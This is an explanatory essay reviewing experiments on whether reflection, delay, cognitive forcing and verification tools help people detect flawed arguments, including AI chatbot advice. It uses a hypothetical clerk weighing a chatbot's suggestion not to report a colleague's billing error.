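Herec and colleagues published the plans for both of their experiments in advance. The first involved students from four faculties of Masaryk University in Brno, who read Czech translations of the story and arguments on their phones after lectures. They rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either right after reading the argument or two minutes later. Of 392 people who took part, the researchers left out those who hadn't answered a question the analysis needed and those who had worked out the aim of the study. The remaining 347 gave these average ratings:

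| Time to reflect | Weak argument | Strong argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

An effect as large as the original would have widened the gap by about 1.2 points on this scale, but the gap hardly changed. The margin of error on that change is about 0.6 points either way, estimated from the spread of the ratings. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect of the size first reported, but it is compatible with one about half as large.

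Ratings of both arguments were about 0.15 lower after two minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. If it were real, it would suggest that people became slightly less willing to accept either argument but no better at telling the two apart.

In the second experiment, with 717 students, Herec and colleagues found that the strong argument did persuade people more than the weak one, but the effect was very small and no larger for students who had time to deliberate. They conclude that the interaction between argument strength and time to deliberate either doesn't exist or depends on unidentified features of the sample or setting.

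### Whether the story or the students made the difference

The Brno students were much less accepting of the act than the original participants. In the first experiment, 65% of them rated it 1 or 2. A bad argument can hardly lower a rating already at the bottom of the scale, so the low ratings may have hidden some of the effect of argument strength. But ratings still had plenty of room to rise, and two minutes of thought didn't help a strong argument raise them.

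Herec and colleagues suggest that their students were more conservative about sex between siblings than the Harvard participants, and that firm opinions are harder to change. The students also answered together in a lecture hall, which may have made them reluctant to call incest acceptable, although the researchers had asked them to spread out. The researchers did not measure how liberal the students were, and they recommend that future studies do so and use a less controversial topic.

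Whether reflection helps may depend a lot on the topic. The Jury Expert's *The Dangers of Disgust in the Courtroom* (2011) describes an experiment by Russell and Giner-Sorolla in which people read about a violation of a taboo or about one involving harm or unfairness. They then thought of the circumstances that would best excuse it, and the researchers checked whether their judgments changed. Disgust responded less to changes in circumstances than anger did. A pause might therefore help the clerk more than the students in Brno, because the billing error involves money and fairness. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* also suggests that most moral beliefs are probably easier to change by argument than gut feelings about incest. Both points explain why reflection might have failed on this story, but they aren't evidence that it succeeds on others.

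It is also unclear what people did with their two minutes. Someone who has just finished a lecture may spend them waiting for the next screen. An experiment in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* delayed people's decisions about punishing someone and encouraged them to deliberate during the delay. The encouragement makes it more likely that they used the time to think, but the design can't separate its effect from that of the delay.

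### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton and colleagues' other experiment tried to change people's state of mind rather than the time they had. It used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

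x + (x + 1) = 1.10

and x is 0.05, or 5 cents. The sum is easy, so the test mainly measures whether a person checks an answer that feels right.

*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes an experiment in which everyone did puzzles with tempting wrong answers and judged three dilemmas. In each dilemma, someone could save several lives by killing one person. For instance, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen would last for the others. Half the participants did the puzzles first, on the theory that catching a tempting wrong answer would make them more reflective about the dilemmas. They rated the killings as more acceptable, averaging 3.77 out of 7, compared with 3.25 for people who did the dilemmas first. In the puzzles-first group, people who solved more puzzles also rated the killings as more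 acceptable, with a correlation of 0.39.

The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, and later attempts to replicate it mostly failed. Pereira reports two attempts that used the same kind of comparison, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and by Fereday in 2019.

| Experiment | People analysed | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
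| Attie and Knobe | about 300 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |

Fereday's result means little by itself, because an experiment of that size would detect an effect as large as the original estimate only about half the time. Attie and Knobe's larger experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size, but it found a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been chance. Pereira also mentions a 2014 experiment by Paxton and others that did find the effect, using a dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice*, but that experiment seems to have been very small.

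FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed replications, one from a project by Cova and colleagues (2018) and one from a project by Boyce and colleagues (2023). Some of these may be the same experiments Pereira lists, so they shouldn't all count as separate evidence.

The failures may have happened because the puzzles have become too famous. Most of Fereday's Mechanical Turk participants said they already knew them, and someone who remembers the answer "5 cents" doesn't have to catch a mistake. Pereira planned a new version with less familiar puzzles. But Boyce and colleagues recorded a failure in what FORRT calls a "rescue", a further attempt that tries to fix the problems of an earlier one, so better materials don't seem to be enough.

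If the effect were real, it would show that people became more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, which is the utilitarian answer. Whether that answer is better reasoned depends on the moral theory, so the experiment can't show that reflection helps people find flaws. Thinking about total costs and benefits might still help the clerk, because several hundred households lost money. But readers of the trolley dilemma know that five workmen are about to die, whereas the chatbot's answer doesn't mention the households. If the clerk adds up the costs and benefits in the answer, she will still leave them out.

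### Reflective people and people made to reflect

Cognitive reflection can mean a habit of checking one's first answers or a single check that a researcher prompts. A finding about the habit doesn't show that prompting a check would have the same result. People who have checked their answers for years may know more, or may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, and two minutes of reflection can't give anyone else those advantages.

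Paxton and colleagues studied both more time and a reflective mindset. In a follow-up to the puzzle experiment, people with a more reflective disposition also made more utilitarian judgments. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where puzzle scores had almost no relationship with judgments among people who did the dilemmas first. If the habit of reflection affected judgments, it should have done so in that group too.

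The kind of reflection also matters. In *Not all who ponder count costs*, Byrd and Conway (2019) measured people's utilitarian tendencies separately from their deontological ones, meaning their reluctance to cause harm whatever the benefits. Standard dilemmas treat the two as opposites, so someone who accepts a killing to save lives looks less opposed to killing, even if she feels strongly both ways. People who did well on arithmetical puzzles like the bat and ball had stronger utilitarian tendencies only, while those who did well on logical problems, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, had stronger tendencies of both kinds.

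Logical skill seems closer to what a reader needs to find an invalid step in a moral argument. But Byrd and Conway measured what people favoured in dilemmas, not whether they spotted flaws in someone else's reasoning. Danry and colleagues' experiments with headlines came closer to measuring that, and more reflective people did not do significantly better.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) call professional philosophers a "best case" population for reflection because of their extensive training. But *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* describes studies by Schwitzgebel in which ethics professors were no more likely than other philosophy professors to vote, pay conference fees, answer students' emails or avoid being rude. These studies are weak evidence about how well reflective people judge the arguments they read. The comparison group also had training in philosophy, and a person can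 see what is wrong with an excuse and still use it.

### Thinking of reasons before judging

Researchers can also tell participants how to use their time. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Participants judged whether actions were acceptable in 48 dilemmas. The researchers told some to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions.

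The dilemmas varied in the costs and benefits of the action, and in whether a moral norm forbade it ("do not lie") or called for it ("help those in need"). From each group's pattern of answers, the researchers estimated how much people responded to consequences, how much they responded to norms, and whether they leaned towards acting or doing nothing regardless of either. Thinking about reasons made people respond more to norms in all three experiments, but more to consequences in only one. Paxton and colleagues' puzzle experiment would suggest the opposite, since it had linked reflection with counting costs and benefits.

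In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions instead of about reasons did not become more sensitive to norms. How long people took did not consistently explain the results either. So the effect seems to have come from the instruction to look for reasons, not from extra thinking alone.

For the clerk, the effect would depend on which norm came to mind. If it was "Tell customers when you have overcharged them", she would think about the households. If it was "Don't get a colleague into trouble over an honest mistake", she would return to the chatbot's answer, having just read several reasons for it. The participants in these experiments came up with their own reasons, without reading anyone else's argument. The researchers did not control which reasons participants thought of, so the results can't show whether they thought of considerations they would otherwise have missed.

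People who respond more to norms are not necessarily reasoning better. In the logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people who had to justify a quick answer mostly kept it, whether or not it was correct. Telling people to think of reasons may therefore help them defend their first answer better. Asking them to argue for the opposite side is a different task.

### Making the text harder to read

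If smooth prose makes people accept an answer too easily, a chatbot could slow them down with an awkward font or pale lettering, but this would make good advice harder to read as well as bad. Judging by Reber and Schwarz's experiment with coloured statements about cities, pale lettering would probably make the clerk a little more suspicious of both the billing answer and an answer that did mention the households.

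Hard-to-read text could also use up attention she needs to think about the customers. It might help her notice a contradiction, if reading slowly makes her compare sentences. But the answer doesn't contradict itself, and it leaves out the households whatever font it is in.

### What a pause has to work with

Extra time helps with the bat-and-ball puzzle. Someone who checks the answer of 10 cents adds the bat's $1.10, gets $1.20 instead of the stated total of $1.10, and sees that the answer is wrong. The question gives her the total, so any wrong answer will fail this check. But the billing answer passes the same kind of check. The clerk can confirm line by line that her colleague made an honest mistake, that he has fixed the tariff, and that reporting him would cause him trouble. Rereading the answer may even make her more confident in it.

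Extra time helps a reader find an omission only if she suspects that something is missing. One of Pereira's new puzzles asks how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark. The tempting answer is two, although the Ark was Noah's. People who know the Bible story well can miss this because the question reads smoothly and gives them no reason to check the name. Once they suspect a trick, they find it almost at once. In Park and colleagues' study, the question about errors should have raised that suspicion, but participants typically spent several minutes on the task and still missed most of the omissions.

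Suspicion doesn't help readers who lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who had never heard of Noah could think for hours about how many animals Moses took on the Ark without noticing that the name was wrong. In the trivia experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, an honest hedge warned people that an answer was doubtful but didn't give them the knowledge to replace it. The clerk has the knowledge she needs because she knows about the overcharge, but a friend who read only the chatbot's answer might not know that anyone had paid too much.

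What people already believe also affects how they use the time. *Reasoning about climate change* found that deliberation had no significant effect on how people evaluated arguments for believing in climate change or acting on it. The researchers suggest that most people had already heard these arguments and formed an opinion of them, so they didn't need to deliberate. Arguments on the other side were probably newer to them, and for those the results were consistent with deliberation bringing people's evaluations into line with their existing beliefs. This can be reasonable, since an argument against a well-founded belief deserves extra suspicion. But the clerk has heard all her life that people shouldn't tell tales, so extra thought about such familiar advice may change nothing, or may just make her agree with it more firmly.

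*Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* defends people who keep a moral judgment after losing an argument about it. Some sound intuitions are hard to put into words, and it can make sense to trust an expert who could answer the argument. On this view, a participant who still condemned Julie and Mark after two minutes with the strong argument may still have reflected on it. The same defence applies to the clerk if she feels uneasy about the chatbot's answer but can't say why. She would be right to wait and think about the unease.

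The last requirement is a motive to look for trouble, but her motive is to avoid finding it. The same chapter describes a 1970s experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues, in which students chose between two televisions, one beside a person with heavy metal leg braces and the other beside a person without them. When the televisions showed different kinds of comedy, students consistently preferred whichever film put them next to the person without a disability. When both showed the same film, students were much less likely to avoid the person with braces, apparently because they no longer had an excuse. The students made up a flimsy reason on the spot, and the clerk already has a well-written one. If she would rather not report her colleague, an evening to think it over gives her time to find more reasons like it.

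A night's delay could still help the clerk in a way that two minutes in a lecture hall can't, because someone might give her a reason to doubt the answer. A customer might ring to ask why last month's bill was so high, or someone at home might ask who paid for the mistake. In a study the chapter describes, nine-year-olds discussed whether a boy who broke six cups by accident was naughtier than one who broke a single cup while trying to get at some sweets. Most children that age chose the boy who broke six. When children who disagreed talked it over in pairs, they were five times more likely to end up blaming the one after the sweets. A clerk alone with the chatbot's answer has no one to disagree with her, so she would have to come up with her own doubts.

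## Whether directed checks work better than delay

The clerk's evening of thought might help more if she had a specific task. *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements* (Corral and Rutchick, 2024) compared waiting with a directed task, using both versions of the trolley problem. Most people approve of switching the trolley onto the track where it kills one person, but disapprove of pushing the stranger off the bridge.

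In two of their experiments, with about 1,000 people each, some participants judged the dilemma at once and others waited two minutes first. Waiting alone did not change judgments in either version of the dilemma. Other participants read nine arguments against the usual verdict and ticked the ones they were taking into account. In the switch version, these people became less willing to approve of diverting the trolley, by at least a third of a standard deviation. It made no difference whether they read the arguments immediately or after two minutes.

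Judgments changed most when people read the arguments and then waited. On a seven-point scale of how permissible the act was, this group averaged 3.94 and 3.73 in the two experiments, compared with 4.38 and 4.34 for people who judged right after reading. So a pause may help someone who has just read a reason they hadn't considered, although it didn't help the students in Brno, who also had an argument to think about.

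Judgments of the bridge version were much harder to change. Opposing arguments reliably changed them only once across four experiments. Yet Krügel and colleagues changed judgments of the same bridge case substantially with a single sentence of advice. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may respond more to a recommendation than to a list of reasons.

Psychologists call this task counter-attitudinal reasoning, meaning reasoning against one's own view, but the name overstates what the participants did. The researchers supplied the arguments and chose them to oppose the majority's view, whatever the individual participant thought. In the two earlier experiments, some people saw four arguments on each side, and they ticked more of those supporting the usual verdict (about 2.1 versus 1.6). In one of those experiments, this group also ended up more confident than any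 other. An answer with a heading for each side might reassure the clerk in a similar way.

### A changed judgment is not a detected flaw

Corral and Rutchick describe the less typical judgments as more objective. But if diverting the trolley is right, the arguments led people away from the right answer. The researchers didn't vary how good the arguments were, so it's unclear whether people responded to the reasons or just moved toward whichever side they had been shown.

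A check helps the clerk only if it makes her doubt flawed answers more than sound ones. For example, even if the company had already refunded everyone, a list of nine reasons to report her colleague could lead her to decide against keeping quiet.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designers build the check into the software through cognitive forcing, an interface or procedure that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. A chatbot could make users enter their own view before showing its answer, delay the answer, or show it only on request.

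Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that adopted them would annoy its customers to protect them from mistakes that many would never discover.

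Holding back the AI's answer is another form of delay, so the clerk would still need something to do while she waited. She could enter her own verdict first, but that may commit her to it, as justifying a quick answer seemed to do in the logic experiments by Trouche and colleagues. She might do better to write down whom the decision affects and leave the verdict until later.

Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment with 214 people and GPT-4o. Participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task, such as analysing product reviews, and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which in one case was a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

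People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly less often than the control group. These results are less clear than the paper's summary, which describes the question about assumptions as the most effective at reducing overreliance and reports no added mental effort.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite effect, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half those in the control group. However, it also found that people did better on the tasks with errors, while in the raw results they did worse. One of the two may have its outcome coded backwards. If the error is in the second analysis, the question helped, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

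Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but those who answered it accepted flawed work most often, so participants' opinions of a check were a poor guide to whether it worked.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most participants could open a GPT-4o-based chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

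In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure probably overstates how many people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one most people think of first, so some participants were presumably agreeing with a mistake they had already made. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. But the clerk may be like those participants, since the chatbot recommends what she was already hoping to do.

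Time also made little difference in the second experiment. People with a 30-second limit followed the wrong answers they consulted 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no limit.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people who had consulted the chatbot rejected its answer.

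| | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

In the d′ calculation, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. The d′ values suggest that people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice. Even so, participants with payment and feedback solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot.

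Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, and the clerk would get neither. They also did not test cognitive forcing, although their chatbot worked rather like the version in which the AI answers only on request. People opened the chatbot on about half of the puzzles and then mostly followed its suggestions, so having to ask was not enough to make them check.

### Tools for looking things up

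Another approach is to make checking easy. Digital Trends reports a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used a fake AI health assistant that gave them some false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Seeing a button for verifying its claims had almost no effect. People who used the button trusted the assistant less and found its information less credible, but only half of those given the choice used it. People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click, so checking may not explain all the difference.

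In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, and recorded which web pages they opened. A chatbot answered three of the questions wrongly, and people could click a button to open a web search. Of the 199, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked.

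People who visited more websites were not more accurate either. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. A quick search could therefore easily seem to confirm it. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the link was not significant when the chatbot was wrong.

A moral argument gives a reader even less to look up. The clerk could confirm every statement in the billing answer, but she couldn't look up whether those statements are enough to justify keeping quiet. Searching for the refund rules would help, but she would have to think of the households first.

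### Four checks on the billing answer

The clerk could instead check the reasoning itself, and the table lists four ways to do so. In the experiments the table mentions, nobody used these checks to find a flaw in a moral argument by reading it themselves, so any claim about how well people could do this is a hypothesis.

| Check | Cue or flaw it addresses | Closest evidence | Moral material? |
|---|---|---|---|
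| Restate it as premises and a conclusion | Ease and confident wording; invalid steps, contradictions | Ghosh and colleagues: question about assumptions, unclear result | No, writing plans |
| Ask who or what is missing | An appearance of completeness; omissions | Park and colleagues: better detection with targeted prompts | Yes, but an AI did the checking |
| Argue the other side | A welcome verdict; one-sided reasons | Corral and Rutchick: changed judgments, mainly in one dilemma | Yes, but without flaws to find |
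| Judge a plain version | Ease, confidence and eloquence | Yazan and colleagues: friendly wording raised agreement with wrong answers | No, factual questions |

**Restating the argument** produces the same list for the plain and the polished answer:

> 1. Your colleague made an honest mistake.
> 2. He has corrected the tariff.
> 3. Reporting him would get him into trouble.
> 4. Reporting him would not prevent any more errors.
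>
> So you should talk to him privately and not report him.

Once the confident and eloquent phrases drop out, the clerk can ask what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. Here, it would have to be true that nothing else counts strongly in favour of reporting him. That premise looks doubtful once she has written it down, and she knows enough about the bills to see why.

This might take her a few minutes for a four-sentence answer, but much longer for a 700-word one. It can also cause false alarms, because every argument has unstated premises and most are harmless. One harmless premise in the answer is that the colleague still works there. An unstated premise is a problem only if the conclusion depends on it and there is reason to doubt it.

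**Asking who or what is missing** is quicker. The clerk lists everyone the billing error affected, perhaps her colleague, her employer, herself and the households, and what each would gain or lose if she kept quiet. Then she looks for each of them in the answer and finds that it leaves out the households. If she writes the list before she opens the chatbot, its answer can't influence whom she includes.

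If she has time for only one check, this is probably the best choice, because omissions were the flaw readers missed most often in Park and colleagues' study. But the list has no natural end. She could add her colleague's family, the company's shareholders and next year's customers, and an answer that ignored them might still be sound. When Park and colleagues told an AI checker to look for a missing premise, it also flagged half of the clean reasoning.

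False alarms matter less when they are cheap to investigate. Let p be the chance that a suspicion is correct, A the cost of following up a false one, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Following it up is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a pointless phone call to the refunds team wastes 10 minutes of the clerk's time, and a missed omission does harm that she would spend 10 hours to prevent. Then the call is worthwhile if the chance that she is right about the omission is above 10/610, or about 1.6%, so a check can be useful to her even if it is usually wrong. A reviewer who rates thousands of answers to train a chatbot needs a more accurate check, because each false alarm helps train the model away from sound answers.

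**Arguing the other side** means writing the best case for reporting him. It might run:

> Several hundred households have paid too much, and the company can't refund them until it knows about the error. It may also be more lenient if it hears about the mistake now than if a customer finds it.

Writing this might also lead her to an option that the chatbot's answer missed, which is to ask her colleague to report it himself.

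The trolley experiments suggest that she should do this first and then sleep on it. But their participants were given a list of arguments. On her own, she might write a weak argument, such as "rules are rules", reject it and feel surer than before. She could ask the chatbot to make the case for reporting, which would probably give her two equally fluent answers to compare. That would take a minute or two, plus reading time.

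The main drawback is false alarms. In a real dilemma, both sides usually have good reasons, so finding a good reason to report him doesn't show that the first answer was flawed. She has to check whether the answer considered that reason and explained why other reasons outweigh it.

The clerk could also challenge her own view by comparing her case with a similar one. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people judge more consistently when they consider two versions of the trolley problem together. The clerk could ask whether she would keep quiet if the wrong tariff had cost the company money and benefited customers. If not, she needs a reason for treating the two errors differently. But she could also become consistent by deciding to keep quiet in both cases.

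Judging a plain version of an answer shows a reader how much of her confidence came from the wording. If the polished billing answer convinces her and the plain one doesn't, the wording made the difference. But both versions have the same gap in reasoning, so comparing them won't reveal it. This check may be more useful to a reviewer comparing two drafts, who might otherwise favor the one with better prose.

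Yazan and colleagues had a chatbot give some people answers in neutral wording and others the same answers in a friendly style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the friendly style. But the friendly style did not significantly lower people's accuracy, so the evidence for neutral wording is suggestive at best.

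A chatbot can produce a plain version in seconds, but the clerk would have to check that the argument is the same. In the experiment on emotional wording, language models altered the reasoning in about one rewrite in ten. A plain version can also make a sound answer look worse. If the original said "he might lose his job" and the plain version says "he will lose his job", the clerk could reject the original for an exaggeration it didn't contain.
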